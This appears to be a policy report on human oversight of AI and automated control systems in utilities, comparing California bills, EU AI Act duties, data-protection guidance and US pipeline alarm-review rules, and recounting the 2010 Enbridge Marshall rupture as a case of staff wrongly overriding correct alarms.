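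The reasons for the May changes were flexibility and cost. The CPUC estimated that the April version would cost utility customers about $1.4 million a year (Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2026). After the amendments, the committee put the cost in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The whole package of amendments therefore probably saved around half a million dollars a year, and the four conditions accounted for only part of that. This is a small sum compared with the cost of one serious gas explosion. The case for flexibility is stronger, since a leak grader and a switching program need different kinds of review, but the four conditions were general enough to fit both.

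### Supporters and opponents

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill with unions of utility workers, engineers and school employees. In a statement quoted by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, the federation acknowledged that utilities currently use AI tools to shorten long document searches. It worried about errors in that work and about utilities later using AI for core operational decisions without proper rules. It argued that small errors in maps or control recommendations can cascade into wildfires or gas leaks. The unions also wanted to protect experienced staff from displacement, which gave them an interest in the staffing clause, but the queue in the example above shows that the clause mattered for safety as well.

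The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill defined an AI model so broadly that it would cover outage management, power plant controls and other systems that utilities have used for decades. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) quotes that objection alongside McNerney's case for the bill, which repeats his April argument word for word. He warned of hallucinations and job losses but did not address the definition. The floor analysis comes closer to answering the objection by suggesting that the CPUC may need to judge uses of AI case by case, so that its rules do not impede tools that improve safety. It adds that early results from AI tools for wildfire prevention look good.

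Opponents also claimed that the CPUC is not equipped to regulate AI models. The floor analysis notes that the CPUC already has broad authority over utility safety but has adopted no specific safety rules for AI in operations, and may not know which models all the utilities use. The disclosure standard would have filled that gap and shown whether the unions or the Chamber described these systems more accurately.

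The publicly owned utilities remained opposed after the amendments. The Southern California Public Power Authority, which represents some of them, objected that requiring policies consistent with CPUC standards would extend the CPUC's power to utilities that answer to local officials. This objection is partly right. The CPUC would have set those standards, but the bill gave it no power to approve the policies or ban a public utility's model. The Authority also complained that a utility would have to write a policy even if it used no AI. The bill's text supports this complaint, because it applied to "each" publicly owned electric utility.

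San Diego Gas & Electric and Southern California Gas had opposed the introduced bill "unless amended", but in May they were listed as opponents without that condition. PG&E and Southern California Edison were listed as neither supporters nor opponents.

The state's licensing board for engineers joined the opponents late. The Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (2026) had SB 1011 on its agenda for possible action at a meeting that began on May 14. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses did not list the board as an opponent on May 18 but did in its updated analysis on May 20. Neither analysis gives the board's reasons, but one may have been that the April amendments dropped the requirement that a licensed engineer approve engineering decisions.

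### The end of the bill

SB 1011 passed every committee that voted on it. The energy committee approved it 13–3 on April 13, the privacy committee 7–2 on April 20 and the appropriations committee 5–2 on May 14. It then needed 21 votes in the full Senate. According to LegiScan, McNerney instead had it moved on May 28 to the inactive file, a list of bills that their authors have set aside and may bring back. That was one day before the Senate's deadline to pass its own bills, according to the legislative calendar in the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists papers. The bill's official history gives no reason for the move.

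LegiScan lists no action after that. California's constitution bars nearly all votes to pass bills after August 31 of an even-numbered year. There are exceptions, such as urgency measures, but SB 1011 did not qualify for one. It therefore cannot become law in the 2025–2026 session, which formally ends on November 30. The bill's records list no successor, and McNerney cannot introduce one until the new session opens in December.

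### SB 833 and state-run infrastructure

SB 833, McNerney's earlier bill for state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure such as energy systems and dams, had passed the Senate 37 to 0 in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) describes three main duties. A person had to monitor the AI system in real time, a person had to approve any plan or action before the system carried it out, and the agency had to assess the system every year.

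The approval duty had an exception that SB 1011 as introduced lacked. If the agency's oversight staff found that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency had to review the system's actions periodically instead. That would have accommodated a device as fast as a recloser. But the staff who administered the approval rule also decided when to set it aside, and the bill did not define a substantial disruption, so an agency short of reviewers could have found nearly any approval step disruptive.

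An agency that used the exception would have had no overrides to count, though periodic review of a fair sample could have produced an error rate. The yearly assessment had to cover the system's performance, safety, compliance and risks, and any changes needed in human oversight. An override rate would have suited this assessment, but the bill did not require one. The agency had to send a summary to the state's Department of Technology, which could not release it under the public records law, so outsiders could not have compared one year with the next.

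SB 833 required yearly training for oversight staff but none of the protections for reviewers in the April version of SB 1011. An agency could have complied with SB 833 even if its trained reviewer had thirty seconds for each decision and a manager who disliked rejections. The two bills would have worked better together, with SB 833's yearly assessment used to check whether SB 1011's four conditions were met.

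AGORA's *California SB 833*, a March 2026 copy of the bill, sets a deadline of July 1, 2026 for establishing the oversight. The Assembly committee's version had required it "on or after" that date, which set no deadline. The bill was still pending in the Assembly on May 20, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

The Assembly committee also describes a survey in which California's Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk ADS. All 198 that replied reported none, which the committee found difficult to reconcile with their growing use of AI. Some of those answers may have been correct, because the state's inventory law covers decisions about housing, jobs and similar matters. SB 1011's disclosure standard would also have relied on self-reporting, and utilities might likewise have disagreed about which uses were "high risk" under the May wording.

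### Arizona's inquiry into utility AI

Arizona has started by asking utilities what AI they use. On March 24, 2026, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened docket AU-00000A-26-0060 at the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities. The commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) requests information from electric, natural gas and larger water companies about AI in operations such as planning and forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. The commission plans a workshop before the end of the year.

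The announcement's request to utilities does not cover who can override a system, whether a person must approve its actions or what records the utility keeps. It emphasizes efficiency and reliability. Márquez Peterson told Priest, in *Power play*, that conference discussions about using AI to make the energy industry more efficient had inspired her. A utility could describe its approval steps when reporting on storm response, but it could also answer the request by merely listing its software.

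*Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), in the trade publication EEPower, recommends that regulators require human authority over any action that changes the state of the grid, together with a complete, tamper-proof audit trail. The commission has not requested this. Under the proposal, an action could rest on either a human decision or a "human-approved protocol", so a recloser could keep operating on settings that an engineer had approved in advance. The article also recommends logging every retraining of a model the way utilities already log changes to protection settings. If the override rate changed suddenly, an analyst could then check whether the model had changed on the same day.

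## European Union rules for AI in electricity, gas and water supply

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the kind of law that California set aside. It requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can override them, and organizations that use the systems to put competent staff in charge of overrides. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in electricity, gas and water supply. They do not include calculating an override rate, and the Act may not cover many of the advisory tools whose overrides would be easiest to count.

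The Act calls the developer of a system the "provider" and the organization that uses it the "deployer". Here the deployer is a utility, which often buys the system from a vendor. A utility that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

### When a utility's system is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so a program is not high-risk merely because a gas company runs it. The program must also be an AI system, which the Act defines in nearly the same way as the amended SB 1011, so a recloser with fixed settings probably does not qualify.

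The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments signed in July, redefined "safety component" to cover components whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. The amendments exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimization, service efficiency and similar purposes. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, even if the vendor sells it as an efficiency tool.

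Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that "directly protect" its physical integrity or people's health and safety. The European Commission based its draft guidelines on this idea and published them on 19 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). They therefore predate the new definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

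According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft also requires the utility to be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate directive. If two gas distributors ran the same software but only one was designated, only that one would have duties under this entry.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page based on the draft, sorts a number of utility tools:

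| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | Only enriches the operator's decision |
| Warning of impending outages | No | One precaution among several, and the operator acts |
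| Prediction of maintenance needs on gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecast of grid imbalances | No | No direct link to harm |

The two anomaly detectors are almost the same tool, and a vendor could probably get either answer by changing the product description. The Commission's reasoning on outage warnings is also incomplete, because it points out that a false warning doesn't cause an outage but doesn't discuss missed warnings. Operators who depend on the tool may stop looking for trouble themselves, so a missed warning can lead to an outage they would once have prevented.

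An operator's presence between the tool and the grid thus counts towards exempting the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took nearly the opposite approach in its 2025 TechDispatch. It argued that an organization should treat a system as autonomous if operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The paper does not interpret the law, but its approach is better for safety. The Commission's approach is also awkward for measuring override rates. An advisory tool with an approval step, which is more likely to be exempt, produces a decision to count every time, while a sensor that feeds an automatic valve produces hardly any.

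### A gas-pressure controller and a billing chatbot

Suppose a vendor sells a program that learns from past demand, weather and flow, and sets the pressure at the stations that feed a town's gas network. Operators can override any setting from the control room. If the pressure is too high, gas may escape through weak joints. If it is too low, flames go out, and unburned gas may escape when the pressure returns.

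The Commission's examples include no such controller. The closest is the water-pressure sensor, which is high-risk even though it only measures pressure, so the case for treating a program that sets gas pressure as a safety component is even stronger. The vendor could cite the pipeline-maintenance example and argue that a mechanical valve at each station would shut off the flow if the program failed. That argument would not cover low pressure if the valves guard only against high pressure.

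The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that do minor work, such as narrow procedural tasks or preparation for a human assessment. McCann FitzGerald expect these exemptions to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects it does more than support a person's work. The controller is therefore probably high-risk for a designated critical entity.

A controller might also be high-risk by another route, which covers safety components of regulated products that need a third-party assessment. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the laws on pressure equipment and gaseous fuels among those that apply to such products. The rules for this route start later, but a controller covered by both routes would presumably have to comply from the earlier date.

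A chatbot that explains gas bills is user assistance and would not be high-risk under the infrastructure entry. If the utility also used it to assess customers' creditworthiness for a payment plan, another Annex III entry might apply. Either way, customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, under a rule in force since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

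The difficult case is a customer who tells the chatbot that she smells gas. A reply about her payment date could put her in danger, so the rule on dangerous failures, read literally, might cover a billing tool. A court would probably not read the rule that broadly, but the utility can avoid the question by sending every mention of a gas smell to its emergency line.

### The dates after the Omnibus

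The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July, the European Parliament and Council signed amendments that postpone them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendments took effect on 27 July. According to Legal 500, the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so utilities cannot count on another delay.

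The postponement covers the articles on logs, human oversight and the utility's own duties, but the Omnibus did not change their wording. It does not cover Article 72, on the provider's monitoring after sale, which is in another chapter and has formally applied since August 2026. But that article concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until the later dates. In practice, the monitoring duty for a gas-pressure controller probably starts in December 2027 as well.

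Many systems will be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the Omnibus's preamble, this exemption applies by type and model. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may affect some municipal suppliers.

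This exemption helps manufacturers more than people concerned about drift, because drift can affect a controller even when its design never changes. The amended article also leaves unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change.

### What the provider and the utility must do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the staff in charge must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. For the gas controller, a safe state might mean holding the last good pressure, because shutting off the gas could create another hazard.

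Unlike the original version of SB 1011, Article 14 does not require approval for each output. The controller could adjust the pressure every few minutes without waiting for anyone, provided that an operator could intervene. This avoids the problem California had with reclosers, but it also means that a low override rate may reflect how seldom anyone checked the controller's decisions.

Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by both the provider and the utility. Overrides are surely relevant to these purposes, but the article does not mention them. It lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must show who verified the results, but the article has no similar requirement to record who changes a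 gas pressure.

Article 26 requires the utility to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unlike the April version of SB 1011, the article does not explicitly protect reviewers who reject an output or mention time to review it. The utility must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities.

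The utility must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for gas, because demand peaks in winter and the natural baseline for January is the previous January. A utility that deletes its January logs in July can't make that comparison. "Suited to the system's purpose" could be read as requiring at least a year, but a utility short of storage might keep logs only for the six-month minimum.

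### From the control room to the vendor

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Utilities may supply some of this data, which could include override records. In a hypothetical example, ten utilities use the gas-pressure controller, and each receives 2,000 proposed settings a quarter. Operators at each utility normally override about 40 of them (2%). In the quarter after the vendor updates the software, they override about 100 (5%).

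The best argument for sending override records to the provider is that the provider can compare utilities. Suppose ten utilities each record 60 extra overrides after the same software update. Any one of them could blame a cold spell or a new shift supervisor, but the provider sees 600 extra overrides across all ten and has good reason to suspect the software. An increase at only one utility would more likely come from a faulty sensor or a change in staff.

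Records of overrides may not reach the controller's vendor. If an operator changes the pressure through another vendor's SCADA system, the controller's log shows only that the actual pressure differs from its setting. Someone at the utility has to match the two logs and add the reason for the override. The utility then has to decide that the overrides are relevant enough to report. The controller's vendor may also be reluctant to request evidence that its product has become worse.

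The instructions for use are the most promising remedy. The provider writes them, and the utility must base its monitoring on them. If they required a quarterly report of overrides, the reasons for them and the number of settings operators could have changed, the utility would have a clear duty to track these figures. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, and could add an override count there. But the Omnibus's preamble describes the template as voluntary.

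None of these four articles requires an override rate, defines its denominator, sets a baseline or specifies how large a change should trigger an investigation. Article 15 does require the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, so a utility will have an official accuracy figure but no official figure for how often its operators should be expected to override the system.

### How data protection regulators test human review

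European data protection regulators have said more than the Act does about how to check whether human review is real. The two guidance documents below concern decisions about people, such as welfare claims, job applications and loans, and were not written for control rooms.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, lists override frequency and the rate at which staff detect errors as possible performance indicators. It also calls for organizations to record and analyze all overrides, audit a sample of decision logs, and measure operators' reaction times. The checklist is a self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance.

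*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends logging every override and the reason for it, documenting a tolerance for errors, and keeping caseloads manageable. It also suggests manual reviews when results fall below acceptable levels, and "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

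The EDPS has a similar idea, which is to insert artificial anomalies and measure how accurately and quickly operators respond. This is the most valuable item for utilities because it measures the catch rate directly. The arithmetic from the start of this report can then be turned around:

error rate = (override rate − false-override rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-override rate)

Suppose operators catch 40 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 80%. Auditing correct outputs gives a false-override rate of 2%, and the live override rate is 5.12%. The estimated error rate is then (5.12% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 4%. But operators may be more alert during a test than on an ordinary night shift. If their real catch rate is only 60%, the error rate is about 5.4%, so the estimate based on the test is too low.

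A utility should plant such errors in a training simulator, never in live pressure settings. The EDPS limits these exercises to occasions when they cannot harm anyone. Simulated errors must also be as subtle as real ones, which is hard to achieve for faults nobody has seen yet.

Utilities could use override logs with reasons and workload limits almost unchanged, but sampling needs some care. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of logs. If operators overrode 40 of 2,000 pressure settings, that sample would contain about 200 records but only about four overrides. A utility would do better to review all 40 overrides and sample from the settings that operators accepted, which contain the errors they missed.

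Other advice in the checklist fits control rooms less well. It recommends that operators do nothing else while they oversee a system, but a control room operator also has a network to run. It also recommends that two people independently review decisions with a high impact on individuals, which could work for a change to a pipe's pressure limit but would be too slow for a fault in progress. Appeals by affected people are of little use when a wrong switching plan takes effect within minutes. Authority to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal helps only if the control room can run the network safely without that system, so operators need regular practice in doing so.

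The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a deficient design and should not go into production. For a utility, what frequent overrides indicate depends on the reasons for them. An operator who rejects feeder B because a crew is about to work there may have information that the software lacks. Fifty such overrides a month would be a good reason to connect the software to the crew schedule, but they would not show that its calculations had become worse.

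## The monthly review of manual values and silenced alarms in US gas control rooms

Large US gas utilities have had to review some of their overrides every month since 2012. Under 49 CFR 192.631, a federal rule on pipeline control rooms, the review must cover safety-related readings that staff have replaced by hand and alarms that staff have silenced. The rule doesn't mention AI or override rates, but unlike the EU's AI Act, it sets a fixed interval for the review. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, issued the rule in 2009 and last amended it in 2017. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the text in force in July 2026.

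The rule calls the gas company an "operator" and the person at the screen a "controller". A controller may control equipment directly through SCADA or alert someone else to act, according to the Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2009), the notice that announced the rule.

The monthly check applies to a control room that runs a distribution network with at least 250,000 services (the pipes that connect customers to the mains) or a transmission line with a compressor station. Other control rooms have to follow only the paragraphs on fatigue, records and giving regulators their procedures. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), a non-binding guidance document, covers less obvious cases. A local gas company with a short transmission line must follow the whole rule if that line has a compressor, even a small one that it rarely uses. A holding company with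 several control rooms, each below 250,000 services, is exempt even if their combined total is far higher, unless the rooms back each other up. Two rooms with 150,000 services each could therefore lose the exemption if either can take over from the other.

The rule covers controllers even if their SCADA system detects trouble and puts the pipeline in a safe state by itself.

### What goes on the list

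A SCADA "point" is a single item of data, such as the pressure at a regulator station, the position of a valve, or a value that software calculates from other readings. At least once each calendar month, the utility must identify the points affecting safety that fall into any of four groups.

| Entry | What has happened | Is it an override? |
|---|---|---|
| Off scan | Someone has told the SCADA host to stop updating the point | Yes, a person has disabled part of the system |
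| Alarm inhibited | The reading still arrives, but its alarm no longer reaches the controller | Yes, for the same reason |
| Forced or manual value | Someone has entered a value that replaces the sensor's reading | Yes, in the mild form that replaces an input |
| False alarm | An alarm reported a condition that did not exist | No, it is an error by the system |

An alarm is an output because it classifies a reading as abnormal, though many alarms only compare the reading with a fixed limit. A controller who dismisses an alarm therefore overrides it, but the monthly review does not list dismissals. It includes a dismissed alarm only if somebody concludes that the alarm was false.

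PHMSA defines a false alarm as one that did not reflect the actual condition on the pipeline, or that could mislead a controller into believing in a condition that did not exist. PHMSA would count alarms during a test as false if nobody phoned the control room first, but not if the controller knew about the test, because they would then accurately report work in progress.

The rule is somewhat unclear about which points its time limit covers. The list includes points with forced or manual values "for periods of time exceeding that required" for maintenance or operations. Read strictly, this limit applies only to forced and manual values, so a point that was off scan for ten minutes belongs on the list, while a pressure forced for exactly the length of a calibration does not. A utility might reasonably apply the limit to inhibited alarms as well. In practice, it should extract every entry,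 because it can't tell which ones lasted too long until it has compared them with the maintenance or operating work.

The "each calendar month" requirement also allows almost two months between reviews. A utility that reviews its points on March 1 and again on April 30 has complied, but a value that a controller forces on March 2 could stay on the screen until the April 30 review.

### A month's review

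In a hypothetical example, a gas utility has 2,000 safety-related points. The March search finds 12 points off scan, 20 inhibited alarms, 8 forced values and 6 false alarms. The search has to cover the current state of every point as well as the month's log of changes, because the review is meant to catch entries such as a value that someone forced in January and forgot, which would not appear in the March log. Someone has to identify false alarms separately, by comparing the alarms with field reports, because the software can't detect them.

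An analyst then matches the 40 human actions with work orders. Thirty-one began and ended with a job, while five began with a job but stayed in place after it was finished. In one of those five, a controller forced the pressure reading at a regulator station to 55 psi on March 3 so that a technician's calibration would not set off alarms. The technician finished at noon, but nobody restored the live reading until March 19. For 16 days the screen would have shown 55 psi even if the real pressure had been 70, and any software that used the reading would also have worked from 55.

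The last four actions match no work order, so the analyst asks the controllers about them. One controller inhibited an alarm by clicking on the wrong line. The night shift silenced the other three alarms, understandably, after dozens of interruptions. All three are at one station, where a failing radio link makes the readings jump. The right correction is to repair the link, because switching the alarms back on would clear them from the list but bring back the interruptions, and the night shift would probably silence them again.

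PHMSA guidance calls for utilities to find the cause of a non-functional alarm and return the point to service promptly. Utilities should also list each deficiency with its discovery date, corrective action and completion date, and analyze the list for root causes, common causes and trends. This analysis comes close to using overrides as a safety signal, although it covers deficiencies rather than overrides themselves.

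The nine late or unexplained entries are the ones worth tracking over time. All 40 actions amount to 2% of the points, but that share mostly reflects how much maintenance the utility did. If it calibrates twice as many instruments in April, the number of forced values may double even though nothing is wrong. The nine entries are 0.45% of the points, and a rise in that share would be harder to explain by workload. It could mean that sensors are failing, or just that operators have become careless about restoring live values, which is not a software problem.

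### Yearly reviews and inspections

Every calendar year, at intervals of at most 15 months, the utility must also verify the alarm descriptions and set-points (the values at which alarms go off), review whether its alarm plan works, and check that controllers have enough time to analyze alarms and react to them.

The set-point check catches silenced alarms that the monthly list misses. A controller who is tired of an alarm at 60 psi could raise its set-point to 65. The alarm would then stay silent between 60 and 65 psi, but it would not appear in the monthly search because no one had inhibited it. Under PHMSA's guidance, controllers should not be able to change set-points for critical limits, but they may adjust those for earlier warnings. A utility that wants a full count of silenced alarms should log those adjustments too.

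For the workload review, PHMSA counts everything a controller has to do, including phone calls, manual entries, visitors and checking the weather. It does not accept an unchanged workload as proof that the workload is acceptable. The same caution applies to any override baseline, because a steady rate may have been bad from the start.

Neither the rule nor the guidance sets a maximum number of inhibited alarms, a limit on how long a forced value may stay in place after the work ends, or an acceptable number of alarms per shift. PHMSA's reason is that every pipeline is different, and it refers utilities to industry standards on alarm management instead. That is a fair reason for not setting national limits, but PHMSA could still have required each utility to set its own and explain them. A neighboring section, 49 CFR 192.635, does something similar for ruptures by requiring companies to treat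 an unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes as a sign of a possible rupture, unless they have documented why their pipeline needs a higher threshold.

Companies can also shorten the list by narrowing what counts as safety-related. Alday (2015), in *Control Room Management Educational Program July 2015*, a pipeline consultant's newsletter, described companies that were reconsidering their definitions of "safety-related" to reduce the time spent on reviews, and others that had relabeled alarms as "alerts". This is one consultant's impression, without numbers, but the incentive is clear. If the utility in the example reclassified 600 of its 2,000 points as not safety-related, including five of the nine problem entries, the count would fall to four and the rate from 0.45% to 0.29% without any repairs. PHMSA defines the term broadly, to cover any operational factor that is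 necessary to keep the pipeline intact or that could help someone recognize a developing emergency. But the utility still decides which points to designate as safety-related, so an inspector who compares months should ask how many there were in each.

Inspectors can require records showing compliance and documents showing that any deviation from the procedures was necessary for safety. States inspect many of the pipelines within their borders. *Control Room Management* (Herrin, 2016), a presentation from the Texas pipeline regulator, lists monthly alarm analysis with records and a process to correct faults and return points to service. It also lists controllers' ability to change limits, inhibit alarms and take points off scan, and the metrics a company uses to judge whether its alarm plan works. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *GT Control Room Management 2025* (2025), a set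 of inspection questions, also covers alarm management.

PHMSA changed many of its pipeline rules in 2026 but apparently not the monthly review. Hainline, Olenchuk and Kim (2026), in *PHMSA Issues Multiple Rulemakings*, summarized a package of 40 proposals and rules from April 24. None of its ten proposals or thirteen ordinary final rules concerns control-room reviews. The most relevant proposal would give companies 90 days instead of 14 to bring rupture-mitigation valves into operation on a new or replaced section of pipe. PHMSA's *Cited Regulation Information* lists enforcement cases opened since 2010 by the paragraph of the regulations they cite. These cases are a limited guide to the quality of overrides, because a company can violate the monthly requirement just by keeping no records, and meeting the requirement doesn't prevent controllers from dismissing a real leak.

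### The rupture at Marshall

In July 2010, Line 6B, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge, broke open at Marshall, Michigan, and spilled 843,444 gallons of crude oil while controllers explained away the alarms. Because the pipeline carried oil, it came under a parallel rule, 49 CFR 195.446, which according to the eCFR contains the same monthly check in the same words. PHMSA's *Control Room Management*, a page on the rule's history, gives August 1, 2012 as the deadline for alarm management, so the check was not yet mandatory when the pipe broke.

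This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). Enbridge operated the pipeline from Edmonton, Alberta. Its leak-detection software, the Material Balance System (MBS), raised an alarm when it detected a large imbalance in the volume of oil. A 5-minute alarm indicated the fastest leaks, and 20-minute and 2-hour alarms indicated slower ones. Controllers referred these alarms to an MBS analyst, who interpreted them.

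The pipe ruptured at 5:58 p.m. on Sunday, July 25, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once, and by 6:03 p.m. the controller also had a 5-minute MBS alarm and several more pressure alarms. Two minutes later the analyst told him that the cause was column separation, in which a vapor bubble forms because oil doesn't completely fill the pipe. The staff were reassured when the MBS alarm then cleared, but MBS alarms clear after any shutdown because the oil stops flowing. The pressure at the Marshall pump station stayed at zero for the rest of the ten-hour shutdown.

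The controller who took over that evening told investigators that he knew about the planned restart but that nobody had mentioned the alarms. At 9:25 p.m., residents began calling 911 about a strong smell, and firefighters failed to find the source.

The controller restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. The first 5-minute alarm came eight minutes later, and a second analyst again blamed column separation. Enbridge required controllers to shut the line down if they couldn't restore the column of oil within ten minutes, but a shift lead and the analyst told the controller to keep pumping. Another shift lead, using a draft procedure that allowed more time, estimated that filling the pipe would take about 20 minutes. After almost an hour, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at Sarnia, Ontario, had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The controller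 told the terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking". He shut the line down at 5:03 a.m.

The staff then discussed whether to treat the alarms as a sign of a leak or of column separation. When a shift lead asked whether the MBS alarm was valid, the analyst called it "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. The staff restarted the line at 7:20 a.m., received many more alarms, and stopped it at 7:52. The pressure just downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 psi. At the end of his shift, the controller told staff at the terminal that something about the situation felt wrong.

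A third shift noticed the large pressure drop from the evening before and suggested sending someone to walk the line. A regional manager thought this was unnecessary because no one had phoned to report a spill, and he was content to let them restart the line. At 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture, a worker from a local gas utility called to report oil in a creek. Enbridge closed valves on both sides of the break within minutes.

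The two restarts lasted about an hour and a half and pumped about 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total release. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with crude oil exposure, and by the time of the NTSB's report the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

### When the override is the error

The MBS alarms at Marshall were correct, but the staff overrode them by deciding that they meant something else. These were false overrides. A review that assumed people override a system only when it is wrong would have counted these overrides as evidence against the software.

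The analyst's reasoning was also circular. He called the alarm false because there was column separation, but the alarm and the low pressure were much of the reason for believing in column separation. Even if the software was unreliable during column separation, its alarm would not have been evidence that the pipe was sound. Column separation usually occurs where the elevation changes, and the ground around Marshall was relatively flat, though there was a 100-foot rise about 13 miles downstream.

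The staff had some reason for their explanation. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reported that Line 6B had had three column separations in the previous 12 months, and quoted Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert with almost 40 years' experience, who estimated that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. His figure is a rule of thumb, but it shows why the override rate would have been a poor warning. At that rate, 10 of every 1,000 alarms are real, so controllers who judged every alarm correctly would override 99% of them. Controllers who dismissed every alarm would miss every leak, yet they would be right 99% of the time and their override rate would be only slightly higher, at 100%.

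A missing override played a part as well. Enbridge had closed the valves at the Niles pump station because an inspection tool was in the line, so the MBS was no longer getting live pressures from there. The analyst was supposed to correct this by manually entering pressures on both sides of the station, but he realized the software was set up incorrectly only after he had dismissed the first alarm of the morning. He told investigators that this might have affected that morning's alarms. It can't explain the alarms at the time of the rupture, because the valves closed afterwards. A monthly list of manual values that stayed in place too long would not include values that someone should have entered but didn't.

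A monthly review could not have stopped a spill that lasted 17 hours, but reviewers could have examined the three earlier events attributed to column separation and asked what evidence supported each diagnosis. In a column separation, unlike a leak, pressure returns and deliveries catch up once enough oil has gone in. The shift lead's 20-minute estimate was therefore a test of that explanation, and the line did not recover as predicted. For each dismissed alarm, a utility should record the supposed cause, the observation that would confirm it, and whether anyone made that observation.

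Suppose controllers dismiss 60 leak alarms in a year. Pressures and volumes later return to normal in 52 cases, but nobody checks the other eight. Those eight may all be harmless, but reviewers should not record them as false alarms until someone has checked. The label matters because engineers may respond to a long list of false alarms by making the software less sensitive. At Marshall, reviewers who accepted the analyst's word would have recorded the largest warning of the year as a software fault. Applying PHMSA's definition would have prevented this, since the alarms reflected the actual condition of the pipe.

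The current rule requires companies to judge control-room decisions against the outcome only after a reportable incident, when they must determine whether the control room's actions contributed and correct any deficiencies they find. Other paragraphs of the rule address what went wrong between the people involved at Marshall. Controllers must follow a set procedure for passing on information at a shift change, and since 2017 companies have also had to define who may direct or supersede a controller's technical actions. Under PHMSA's guidance, anyone who does so is responsible for the result, and the procedures should cover cases where the controller disagrees.

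PHMSA (2012) alleged in a notice of violation that Enbridge had received multiple alarms but had not carried out its suspected-leak or emergency procedures. The National Energy Board, then Canada's pipeline regulator, concluded that the company had repeatedly misread the alarms and not followed approved procedures. PHMSA proposed a fine of $3.7 million, a record according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*. A consent decree, which is a court-enforced settlement, later required Enbridge to report regularly. Enbridge's *Semi Annual Report* (2018) lists leak alarms in one appendix and temporary suspensions of the MBS leak detection system in another. An inspector can compare the two to check whether leak detection was switched off during a week with few alarms.

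## Pacific Gas and Electric's tree clearance in 2020 and its departure from the risk ranking

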